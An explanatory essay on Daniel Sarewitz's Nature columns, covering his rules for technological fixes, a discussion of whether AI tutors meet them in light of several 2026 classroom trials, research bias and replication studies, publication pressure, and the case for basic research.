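# Daniel Sarewitz's Nature columns on science and technology policy

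## The columns, and three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz is an American scholar of science policy, which studies how governments fund, steer and use research. He took a doctorate in geological sciences at Cornell University in 1986 and worked on research policy for the US House of Representatives from 1989 to 1993. He was also principal speech writer for the committee chairman George E. Brown Jr., according to *Daniel Sarewitz*, a biographical page from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University. Sarewitz helped to found CSPO in 1999 and then co-directed it; he is now an emeritus professor. Much of his work is about why know-how advances quickly on some human problems and hardly at all on others.

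Sarewitz became a regular columnist for the journal *Nature* in 2009. His columns ran on World View, the journal's page of short signed opinion pieces. Kloor (2013), in *Making Sense of the Science Wars*, described his essays as a frequent cause of heated debate. Titles such as *Sometimes Science Must Give Way to Religion*, *Politicize Me* and *Pure Hype of Pure Research Helps No One* suggest why. Arizona State University's staff profile, *Daniel Sarewitz*, lists twenty-one pieces in *Nature* between 2009 and 2013, though some are not columns, such as a 2010 article on energy innovation signed by four people. He wrote columns on bias in published research in 2012, the overproduction of research papers in 2016, and basic research, meaning research done to understand something without a set practical goal, in 2017.

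A commentary from before the column is the best way into his thinking. In December 2008 *Nature* published "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", which Sarewitz wrote with Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University. (Other writers' summaries and replies are the source here for that commentary and for the columns of 2012, 2016 and 2017.)

A technological fix uses technology to solve a problem that people usually see as social or political. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term in 1965 and meant it as praise. According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), the contentious part was his claim that engineering might be inherently the better way to deal with problems traditionally thought of as social, political or cultural, not the idea of solving a problem by engineering. Weinberg,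 who later coined "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer, wanted large government research programmes to take on social problems as a new Apollo project. The historian Thomas Hughes reviewed actual cases and concluded that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix."

Sarewitz and Nelson asked which problems a technological fix will solve and how a funder could tell in advance. Their question is narrower than the general argument about technological fixes, which seems hard for anyone to win.

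### Vaccination and reading lessons

"Three rules for technological fixes" compares two fields, preventing childhood disease and teaching children to read. Both matter a great deal and have attracted much research. Vaccination has advanced enormously, but the paper argues that the teaching of reading has made no comparable progress. The three rules are meant to explain the difference.

The first rule is that the technology itself must contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine meets this rule because it can work even if the nurse who gives the injection doesn't understand immunology, the child doesn't pay attention, and the clinic is badly run. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the ASU News release on the commentary, says that vaccines take care of almost all the variables that matter, and so they work routinely in spite of "a notoriously dysfunctional health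 care system in the U.S."

A method of teaching reading contains much less of what makes it work than a vaccine does. The rest has to come from the teacher, the school and the child. In *Three rules for technological fixes*, a post named after the commentary, the research policy blogger Steven Hill wrote that vaccines work everywhere, while the best way to teach reading depends heavily on context. Sarewitz and Nelson thought this made improvement far harder. When knowledge isn't built into an effective technology, people have to put it into practice through training, incentives, organisations or public policy, and each of those can fail separately.

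The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines meet this rule, even though people have opposed them on moral and practical grounds from the beginning, because the rule concerns agreement about whether they work. A parent can refuse a vaccine and still accept that vaccinated children seldom catch the disease. According to ASU News, Sarewitz and Nelson valued this clarity because it lets parties as different as doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators coordinate. They added that steady improvement of vaccines had tended to answer objections about efficacy and risk. By contrast, no method of teaching reading had won lasting or widespread dominance, and they saw no compelling evidence that the teaching had become more effective even over a century.

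Their third rule is that research is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists, meaning a working technique that practitioners use in much the same way everywhere and can improve step by step. The first vaccine, developed more than two hundred years ago, came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, without basic research behind it. Once it existed, later discoveries could be used to make better vaccines, which could replace worse ones without changing the rest of the system. Research on how children learn to read has no such technique to improve, so a good result in one school may not spread to others.

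When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson wanted governments to keep funding research on it but to stop promising that the research would solve the problem soon. They wanted governments to describe the research as a long-term search for fundamental knowledge and new approaches, with a significant chance of failure. When a problem passes, they expected technology to be unusually powerful, because it can get round the political and organisational obstacles that slow most social progress.

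An obvious worry about requiring an existing core is that every core was once new. A funder who followed that rule strictly would always back improvements to existing technology and would never pay for the first vaccine. The rules also don't account for how much a problem matters. Both worries are weaker if the rules are one filter among several. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) proposed roughly this, using the rules to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing among them and making policy.

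"Three rules for technological fixes" applies its rules to climate change and, as Hill reports it, concludes that research would do better to concentrate on air capture, the removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, than on low- or zero-emission energy. The first two rules support this conclusion, because an air-capture machine acts on the gas directly, whoever emitted it, and anyone can count the tonnes it removes. The third rule seems to support it much less. In 2008 air capture was barely out of the laboratory, whereas solar panels were already a standard product that manufacturers were improving step by step, and their price has fallen steeply since. On this reading the rules conflicted, so choosing air capture took considerable judgement.

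Hill was more interested in who chooses the research. He observed that British governments tend to name a challenge and then let researchers decide which research will meet it. He argued that if Sarewitz and Nelson are right, funders should sometimes be more directive, because some lines of research have much better prospects than others and "researchers aren't always the best people to make that judgment." He also granted that undirected research can have unforeseen impact.

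### Is an AI tutor a standardized core?

Sarewitz and Nelson used teaching as their example of a field without a fix in sight. The AI tutor is now the most obvious candidate. It is a program that can explain a problem, ask a guiding question and respond to a particular student's mistake, and every school can run an identical copy. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote some fifteen years before such tutors reached schools, so they did not apply their rules to AI tutors themselves. The trials below cover mathematics and university courses, so the results are more relevant to their view of teaching in general than to reading.

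Three randomized trials reported in 2026 had very different results. The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average.

The best result came from Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms, chosen at random within each school and grade, used the tutoring mode of Gemini, Google's AI model, in about half their mathematics lessons. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be tiny or very large.

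*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The study randomly chose grades within each school, and weaker students in those grades used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The gain was about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Most of it came in the second year, and the first year's effect was indistinguishable from zero.

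The third trial, at the University of Maryland, found that access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The university's provost had asked for the study before offering the tool to all 40,000 students, Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Half of the instructors added the tutor to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, but the evidence for it was weaker.

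These were three different products, used by students of different ages, so the spread of results doesn't show much by itself. What happened in the classrooms is more informative.

The Sierra Leone trial can't establish whether Gemini meets the requirement that the technology contain most of the cause. Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts for students to type, paired students so that one typed while the other took notes, and led a discussion afterwards. A field monitor at every school charged the tablets and dealt with breakdowns. The comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons, though their teachers had received the same training. No group of students had the structured lessons in pairs without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the software. Strikingly, given that Google makes Gemini, Google & Fab AI write that the intervention "is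 not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's. The trial didn't test the claim about the teachers' contributions.

The Tennessee data come closer to showing what the tutor does when a school simply provides it. Message records from the second year show that 96 percent of students tried Khanmigo at least once. The median student then wrote to it on a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 percent of all messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, but the records show no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

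Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from structured practice, since they resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. They can't rule out some help from the tutor, because the treated grades got the whole package at once and many of the comparison classes used other practice software. But unlike practice, a vaccine works even if the child is unwilling.

Use was lower still in Maryland. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, found in the working paper that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students towards an answer; by default, it gave them the answer. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such large losses from so little use are implausible on their face.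 A rough calculation supports him. If the whole loss of 0.29 SD fell on the 15 percent who used the tool, each of them would have lost nearly 2 SD, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. So either the mere presence of the tool changed how people taught and studied, or thirty instructors were too few to even out the differences between them. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring does harm, and much better evidence that providing an AI tutor doesn't ensure that students get much tutoring.

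Use can be higher when teachers direct students to the tutor. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built it into the lesson, 69 percent of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the 12 hours of use the researchers requested. Barshay describes another of Liu's studies, in an Arizona school district, where teachers assigned the problems and half of 6,000 middle schoolers solved at least two a week with an AI tutor called Goblins. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less, though they may have been keener on mathematics to begin with.

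The AI tutor does better on agreed criteria, because a mathematics test is a fairly clear measure. An outside firm wrote and scored the tests in Sierra Leone, and the Tennessee trial used an assessment that the district already gave to everyone. Results from Tennessee's state test, which the researchers had also registered as a main outcome, were still to come. The Maryland measures are more ambiguous. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some decline would be expected if students ask the tutor instead of looking things up, but they worry that the drop in quizzes, assignments and discussion goes beyond that.

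Even when a test is clear, people can disagree about which result to emphasise. Writing about the Tennessee trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, chose to "anchor on" 0.14 SD. This is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation, and he identifies it as a secondary analysis. The smaller figures, 0.06 to 0.08 SD, are averages over every student the study followed in the assigned grades, including those who had left the remedial programme. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things. Similarly, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the Sierra Leone result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning in eight weeks. That conversion implies that a typical year in the comparison countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD, so the headline figure is large in good part because students there normally progress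 slowly.

*StudentBench* (2026) offers the strongest case for calling an AI tutor a standardized core. The experimenters randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. They gave every AI tutor the same two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for live teaching. Anyone can copy this technique exactly, and *StudentBench* reports that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. But the test was narrow, and because the students had accepted an invitation to take part, it mostly avoided the problem of the unwilling student.

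In ordinary classrooms the technique has not worked as consistently as a vaccine. In Sierra Leone, only grade 8 students gained, by roughly 0.35 SD; the estimate for grade 7 in the same schools was slightly negative. Students who started out stronger gained more. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, from tools that instructors had designed themselves. This result supports the use of AI in teaching but counts against standardization. It looks like teaching as Sarewitz and Nelson described it, where much of the knowledge stays with the teacher.

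People may be overlooking the core, which could be what the Khan Academy platform standardizes. Oreopoulos and Low point out that it standardizes where each student starts, how fast the work moves and what the student practises, all of which vary widely between remedial classes. Any school that adopts the software gets these features for about $15 per student per year. The gains are small next to the 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year from intensive human tutoring, but tutoring costs several thousand dollars per student.

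An AI tutor might then improve this core, provided it is introduced at the right moment in the practice routine. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which the results on a delayed test were most encouraging when the AI was part of a routine that required mastery of each exercise, although those gains were only marginally significant.

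So an AI tutor is not yet a standardized technical core in Sarewitz and Nelson's sense, and better models alone may not make it one. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro midway through the Sierra Leone trial, much as a clinic might switch to an improved vaccine. But Google & Fab AI warn that stronger gains for students who start behind "will not come for free" from more capable AI. They are now running further trials of the same tutoring mode in several countries. If similar lessons produce similar gains there, and continue to do so in schools without a field monitor, the 2008 verdict on teaching will need revising.

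## Bias and overproduction in published research

In his May 2012 column, "Beware the creeping cracks of bias", Sarewitz argued that bias was making published research less accurate.

Every study contains some error. If ten teams test a useless drug and their errors are random, some will overrate the drug and others will underrate it, so their average estimate of its effect will be close to zero. Systematic bias is error that pushes many studies in the same direction. If all ten teams are biased towards finding a benefit, the average will be just as biased, and another hundred studies of the same kind will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

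Sarewitz thought that the errors in the literature were mostly of this second sort, according to *Alarming cracks of bias*, a summary from EASE, an association of science editors. *Sarewitz on Bias in Science* (Pielke, 2012) quotes his explanation at length. He compared the cause, a shared belief that scientific progress means a continual supply of positive findings, to a magnet that lines up iron filings. Almost everyone involved gains from this belief, since scientists get rewards, administrators get influence and the public gets hope. He expected the damage to show first in biomedicine, where companies keep trying to turn results into treatments, but thought it was probably also common in economics, ecology and epidemiology, where it is harder to spot.

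### How bias changes the odds

The column cited a well-known paper by the physician and methodologist John Ioannidis. In it, Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of positive findings that are true:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive findings that are true. R is the number of true hypotheses that researchers in a field test for every false one. The term 1 − β is statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, and β is the chance that it misses one. The term α is the chance that a study reports an effect that doesn't exist (a false positive), and researchers usually set it at 0.05. The top of the fraction represents the true positive findings, and the bottom represents all the positive findings.

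Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so the ratio of true to false hypotheses (R) is 0.1. With power of 0.5, they detect 50 of the true ones, and with α at 0.05 they also get 50 false positives. Half of their positive findings are therefore true.

Ioannidis then adds bias, u, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might drop awkward patients, change the definition of the disease after seeing the data, or report only the outcome that worked. The formula becomes:

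PPV = ([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

If u is 0.2, 10 of the 50 true hypotheses that the studies missed now count as positive, making 60 true findings. But 190 of the 950 false hypotheses that the studies had correctly rejected also count as positive, making 240 false findings. The share of positive findings that are true drops from 50 percent to 20 percent, because there are many more false hypotheses for bias to turn into positives.

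Larger studies can't fix this. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) notes that as both kinds of chance error shrink, the share of positive findings that are true approaches a ceiling of 1 − u/(R + u). In the example, that ceiling is one third, even for a study with unlimited participants. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) point out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that repeating studies helps more. If readers trust only findings that are positive in two independent studies, the true share in the unbiased example rises from 50 to 91 percent. If both studies carry the same bias, though, it rises only from 20 to 38 percent.

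The 2005 paper also describes how shared bias could affect a whole field. If no nutrient affected the risk of a certain tumour, but researchers had linked 60 nutrients to increases of 20 to 40 percent in that risk, those figures would measure only the field's bias.

The statisticians Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis had not proved that most published research findings are false. They agreed that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but they found his argument partly circular. He chose the bias term, and even 10 percent, the level he called minimal, greatly weakens the evidence that any study can provide. His calculations also treat a very strong result much like one that barely passes the 0.05 threshold. Only the kinds of study that he had given at least even odds at the start came out with half or more of their findings true. Ioannidis answered that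 his equations work with any threshold, and that even without bias, fewer than half the findings would probably be true in most research other than large randomized trials.

The arithmetic is right, so the disagreement is about the inputs. Nobody has good measurements of R or u, but there is better evidence on power. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, gathered 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24, and it hadn't improved in half a century, despite statisticians' complaints. With power of 0.24 instead of 0.5, the share of positive results that are true in the unbiased example falls from 50 to 32 percent.

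### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

Replication, or repeating a study to see whether its result holds, avoids most of the guesswork about R and u. Sarewitz relied on replications in *Saving Science*, a 2016 essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*. In one of his examples, a biotechnology company could confirm only six of 53 "landmark" studies.

Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, explain that over about a decade Amgen's scientists tried to confirm published cancer findings before building drug projects on them. When a result failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. The test was hard because the scientists had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, and because they also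 tried the findings in additional experimental models, since a drug has to work in more than one. Amgen did not publish details of the 53 studies, so outsiders can't work out why so many failed.

Begley and Ellis's observations about the failures are probably more useful than the count. The six papers whose findings were replicated had used careful controls and described their complete data. In the other papers, the people analysing the data often knew which samples had been treated. Some authors said they had presented the experiments that supported their hypothesis, although these didn't reflect the whole data set. Ioannidis's u represents this kind of bias.

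Sarewitz's other main figure comes from psychology, and the evidence for it is much more open. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, registered their plans in advance and chose samples large enough to detect the original effects. They judged that 39 percent of the effects had replicated. By the stricter test of statistical significance, 36 percent of the replications succeeded, compared with 97 percent of the original studies. On average, the effects were half their original size.

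Some of Sarewitz's critics thought he generalised too far from such cases. Chemistry World's *Perverse incentives hurt science* pointed out that his essay draws mostly on biomedicine and psychology, where small samples and tiny effects are a constant problem. SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, has since run a much broader test, sampling papers from across the social and behavioural sciences. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 percent of the papers and 55 percent of the individual claims replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

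Success rates were between 42.5 and 49 percent in all three fields with more than 20 replicated papers (business, economics and psychology), which supports Sarewitz's guess about economics. But the evidence points against his essay's suggestion that problems in other fields were likely to be as bad as in biomedicine or worse. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) recruited 56 laboratories to repeat common experiments on cells and rodents. Of the 45 experiments with valid replications, between 20 and 44 percent were successfully replicated, depending on the criterion. Some of the replications had less statistical power than planned, which lowers the figures based on significance. In an earlier project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments were successfully replicated, according to The New York Times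 (2026).

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success and got rates from 29 to 75 percent. They had also selected only positive results, so the replications were bound to find somewhat smaller effects. In almost 10 percent of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, far more than chance would usually produce. In those cases the effect may well depend on the time, place or people studied.

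Still, the replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect an effect of the original size, so chance alone can't explain why half of them failed. On a rough reading, about half of the positive findings in these social science journals would replicate, and fewer would in laboratory biomedicine. The social science figure is closer to the result of the worked example without bias than with it.

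Journals do favor positive results, as Sarewitz complained. Tyner and colleagues examined every claim in a sample of 200 papers and found that about 90 percent were statistically significant. In the worked example, honest testing produces 100 positive results from 1,100 attempts, or 9 percent. Researchers surely choose better hypotheses than the example assumes, but hardly good enough ones to be right nine times out of ten, so many negative results must be missing from journals or have become positive before publication.

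SCORE also measured how much results depend on the choice of analysis. At least five analysts reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought reasonable. The Center for Open Science (2026), in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, reports that 74 percent of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion and 24 percent to no clear effect. A researcher who wants a positive result can often get one by choosing among analyses that colleagues would accept.

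Sarewitz's essay quotes a group of American scientific leaders who wrote in 2015 that finding and fixing flaws is evidence of success. Their argument would be more convincing if the corrections came quickly. Begley and Ellis found that some of the papers Amgen couldn't confirm had led to hundreds of others that built on the original claim without testing it. Some of the unconfirmed papers had also led to clinical trials in patients.

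### Should scientists publish less?

Sarewitz returned to the subject in May 2016 with a column entitled "The pressure to publish pushes down quality". According to ASU News' *Quality over quantity* (2016), he argued that the number of scientific publications has grown exponentially for 250 years, that quality suffers when researchers aim for as many papers as possible, and that the damage spreads as later papers cite the poor ones. He warned that science could end up "drowning in the noise of its own rising productivity". His remedy, quoted in CSPO's *Pressure to Publish*, was to publish much more selectively: "We can start by publishing less, and less often."

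In *Saving Science*, Sarewitz credits the worry about overproduction to Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian of science who predicted a "scientific doomsday" in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Price thought that merely competent scientists would multiply much faster than great ones and gradually drown them out. Exponential growth makes this worse for readers, because each doubling of a literature adds as many papers as were published before it.

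The essay also gives an example of how citation spreads unreliable findings. In 2012 *Science* published a report that the drug bexarotene reduced the plaques associated with Alzheimer's disease in the brains of mice. Other teams couldn't reproduce the finding, but by 2016 about 500 papers had cited the report.

Sarewitz's call to publish less is hard to reconcile with his 2012 column, which regretted that scientists have so little reason to report negative results or repeat experiments. Doing either produces more papers. If editors became more selective but still favored positive findings, they would probably reject negative results and replications first, and the bias would get worse. Publishing less therefore helps only if editors select papers on something other than their results.

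Some journals already do this with registered reports, in which they accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. The psychologist Brian Nosek recommends the format in Science News' *Blame bad incentives for bad science*. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, wants publication to include replication of the key experiments wherever possible, although he admits that funding it is a major challenge. Either reform might reduce the number of papers as a side effect.

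American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* (2025) names Sarewitz's 2016 column as the source of what has become "an accepted truism" and argues that efforts to reduce output are misguided and potentially harmful. According to the article, more papers mean more chances to make breakthroughs and correct errors, and more collaboration and mentoring. It also maintains that ways of encouraging quantity can protect or even improve quality.

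Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is useful for testing this disagreement because it examines whether pressure to publish could ruin research methods even if no scientist ever cheated. Hiring at the French research agency CNRS shows that this pressure is real. The evolutionary biologists it hired in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, and those it hired in 2013 had an average of 22.

The model contains 100 laboratories. Each tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. A laboratory that puts more effort into rigour gets fewer false positives but starts fewer studies. At regular intervals an old laboratory closes. The simulation then draws ten others at random, and the one with the best publication record founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. Over time, effort falls sharply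 and false findings come to outnumber true ones. This happens without any deliberate carelessness, because laboratories that put in less effort publish more and so have their methods copied more often.

Smaldino and McElreath's equations show how strong the temptation to be careless is. Over 100 rounds, a careful laboratory with the model's starting values and power of 0.8 runs about 62 studies and publishes 8 papers, 5 with true findings and 3 with false ones. A careless laboratory with the same power but the lowest level of effort runs 100 studies and publishes 68 papers, 8 with true findings and 60 with false ones.

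The careless laboratory makes more true discoveries, which gives some support to the case for publishing more papers, but a reader has to find them among 60 false ones. Whether more papers are a good thing therefore depends largely on how easily other people can tell the true findings from the false.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Laboratories got half credit for repeating other people's work, and any laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points, equal to 100 new publications. But as Smaldino told Science News, "not everyone gets caught", and the careless laboratories that escape have the best records.

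A simulation can only show that the argument is internally consistent. The careless laboratory in this one confirms two thirds of its false hypotheses, which real reviewers would notice. A little direct evidence comes from Brazil, where experiments replicated less well when the senior author had published more papers in the previous five years. But the correlation was weak (−0.31), and the Initiative warns that some of its correlations could have arisen by chance because it tested so many possible predictors.

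### When papers become cheap to write

Language models can now draft papers and run analyses far faster than researchers can. This could speed up the problems Sarewitz described, or it could make careful work so quick that researchers no longer need to cut corners.

Smaldino and McElreath's equations suggest that the hope is only partly justified. If AI made careful studies as fast as careless ones, the careful laboratory would publish between 12 and 13 papers per 100 rounds instead of 8, still far fewer than the careless laboratory's 68. Most of the advantage of carelessness comes from false positives rather than speed. If journals also published negative results on equal terms, both laboratories would publish 100 papers and carelessness would bring no advantage. On this account, the preference for positive findings, which Sarewitz criticized in 2012, matters more than the volume of papers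 he criticized in 2016.

AI could also change R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses. Ioannidis describes a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. Even with no bias and power of 60 percent, a finding that barely reaches significance has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of being true. An AI system that tries every combination of variables in a large health database would likewise test far more false hypotheses than true ones. One that picked promising hypotheses well would raise R and make the literature more reliable, even if the literature also grew.

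Checking findings is also costly, and one aim of SCORE was to find out whether machines could predict which ones would replicate. Three teams built automated systems, and none was consistently effective, whereas the two methods that relied on human judgement were right 76 and 78 percent of the time on their best measures. SCORE began in 2019, so current models may do better. But missing data would limit any system that tried to rerun an analysis, since only 24 percent of the 600 papers SCORE examined had data available. Where authors had shared both data and code, 91 percent of the results were at least approximately the same when rerun.

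Mathematics has a much better check, because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer verify every step. In Ioannidis's formula, α and u are then practically zero, so practically all accepted results are true, however few of the attempted conjectures were. Publishing many more such proofs would not make any of them less certain. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they intended and decide which theorems are worth reading, so Price's fear that important work will get lost applies here too. For a drug or a teaching method, a computer can recheck the statistics, but somebody has to repeat the study with new patients or students to find out whether the effect is real.

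## Basic research and accountability to the public

Sarewitz traced much of the trouble with published research to a promise that scientists make to the governments that fund them. In July 2017 he wrote a *Nature* column about the "miracle machine", the idea that undirected basic research reliably produces innovation and economic growth. According to Science in Transition's *Shutting down the ‘Miracle Machine’* (2017), he summed up the promise as "give us money, leave us alone and we'll solve the world's problems." He granted that curiosity and luck play a part, but thought basic research had contributed most when researchers had a use in mind. He also thought belief in the miracle machine had allowed hype and poor papers to fester.

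He was probably answering a Washington Post article from two months earlier, *America’s ‘Miracle Machine’ is in desperate need of, well, a miracle*, in which Lander and Schmidt (2017) warned that the United States was neglecting federal research. Eric Lander directed the Broad Institute, a research centre of MIT and Harvard, and Eric Schmidt chaired Google's parent company. They make a good economic argument that companies seldom pay for basic research, because its results are too unpredictable, too far from a product and too early to patent, so governments have to.

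Several of Lander and Schmidt's best examples are directed research, though. The Human Genome Project had a defined target and a $4 billion budget. The grants that led to the internet paid universities to work on the engineering problem of how computers could pass messages to each other. Lander and Schmidt were defending federal research in general, while Sarewitz was attacking one theory of why it produces benefits.

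In November 2010, Sarewitz suggested that raising basic research budgets might be good politics but questionable policy, as Maynard (2010) reported in *Basic research and personal responsibility*. The following March, President Obama wanted another $7 billion for research to help rebuild the economy. In *Science agencies must bite innovation bullet*, Sarewitz (2011) doubted that money alone would do it. He argued that the Department of Defense had driven post-war innovation because it had a focused mission, lasting ties to companies and a budget for buying new technologies early. The civilian science agencies had none of these. He described the contrast as one between "insular" and "integrated" research, not between basic and applied work.

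One piece of evidence Sarewitz gave was that SpaceX had put a spacecraft into orbit and recovered it for less than $1 billion, while NASA said $16 billion wouldn't be enough for its new heavy-lift rocket. The comparison is loose because the two machines are very different.

By 2013 Sarewitz was calling the belief that pure research leads to social benefits a "simplistic and self-serving myth", in a column that Undark's *An Agitator for Science Reform Walks a Fine Line* quotes. That October he praised federal programmes that tied research to national goals, such as new medical treatments and energy technologies. In a blog post replying to him, *Don’t Mess With Basic Science!* (2013), a scientist accepted that much research money should go to practical ends, but defended a substantial core of undirected work because discoveries such as RNA interference, which cells use to silence genes, come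 from unexpected places.

### What Vannevar Bush argued

The theory behind the miracle machine goes back to Vannevar Bush, the MIT engineer who led American military research in the Second World War. His July 1945 report to the president, *Science—the Endless Frontier*, became the standard case for public funding of science. Bush (1945) reasoned that health, jobs and defence depend on new products and weapons, which depend on new knowledge of nature. He claimed that this knowledge could come "only through basic scientific research". In a passage quoted in Tufts Now (2025), he wrote that a country that relied on others for it would be slow in industry and weak in trade. He concluded that the government should pay for basic research and that scientists should choose their own subjects.

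In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes singles out Bush's maxim that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, which many readers took as a definition. Combined with the word "only", the maxim implies that anyone who wants practical results must first fund scientists who aren't seeking them.

Congress argued for years before creating the National Science Foundation in 1950. According to Carnegie Science, Bush's model of public funding, independent researchers and merit-based review became the template for American science policy. Federal spending on basic research rose from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012, which Sarewitz calculates as about a twentyfold increase after inflation.

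Specialists had given up the simple version of Bush's theory well before Sarewitz's columns. Physics Today's *Worth of basic science attacked as a mere "myth"* (2015) cites a 1995 National Research Council report that called the idea of a straight line from basic research to product "simplistic and misleading". Three years later the American Physical Society found that the model had largely been abandoned, but that many academic scientists still believed it. Sarewitz was therefore disputing what scientists tell Congress more than the views of other scholars of innovation.

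### Jets, computers and mice

In *Saving Science*, his 2016 essay for The New Atlantis, Sarewitz called Bush's picture a "bald-faced but beautiful lie". In an interview with ASU News, *What we must do to save science* (2016), he defended the word "lie", saying that Bush, an inventor and engineer, knew better. The essay is milder than the interview and describes Bush as exploiting existing beliefs about the purity of science.

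Sarewitz's alternative history begins with the military as a customer for new technology. The first jet engines of the 1940s needed an overhaul about every hundred hours and used far more fuel than piston engines. No airline would have wanted them, but the Air Force and Navy did, because jets would win battles, and they paid for decades of improvement. Boeing could then base its 707 airliner on a design similar to that of the tanker it was developing for the Air Force. The first digital computer cost about $500,000, filled the space of a small bus and had no immediate commercial use. The military bought computers anyway, and when the science fell behind its needs, the Pentagon's research agency paid universities to build up computer science as a discipline.

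Sarewitz argues that the military steered basic research by supplying the problems, then bought the results while they were still too poor to sell to anyone else. He traces eleven of the thirteen technologies essential to the iPhone to military investment, though he chose successful examples. He concedes that the Pentagon has since lost much of its creativity to bureaucracy, interference from Congress and expensive weapons such as the F-35 fighter, so a mission and a large budget are not enough to keep it creative.

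He also argues that "technology keeps science honest". If engineers use a theory of airflow to design a wing and the wing fails, they will find out, whatever the reviewers of the original paper thought. When research has no such test, only other researchers can check it. His main example is the use of mice to study Alzheimer's disease, which mice don't naturally develop. Many compounds relieved the symptoms that scientists had engineered into mice, but regulators approved only one of the 244 that reached trials between 2002 and 2012, and it doesn't work very well.

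The Alzheimer's case is awkward for Sarewitz because the researchers were trying to cure a disease, not following idle curiosity, and had plenty of money to do it. They lacked a quick, trustworthy sign of whether they were getting closer, and steering research towards a problem doesn't supply one. Aircraft engineers had such a sign, much as vaccine researchers did under the third of the 2008 rules.

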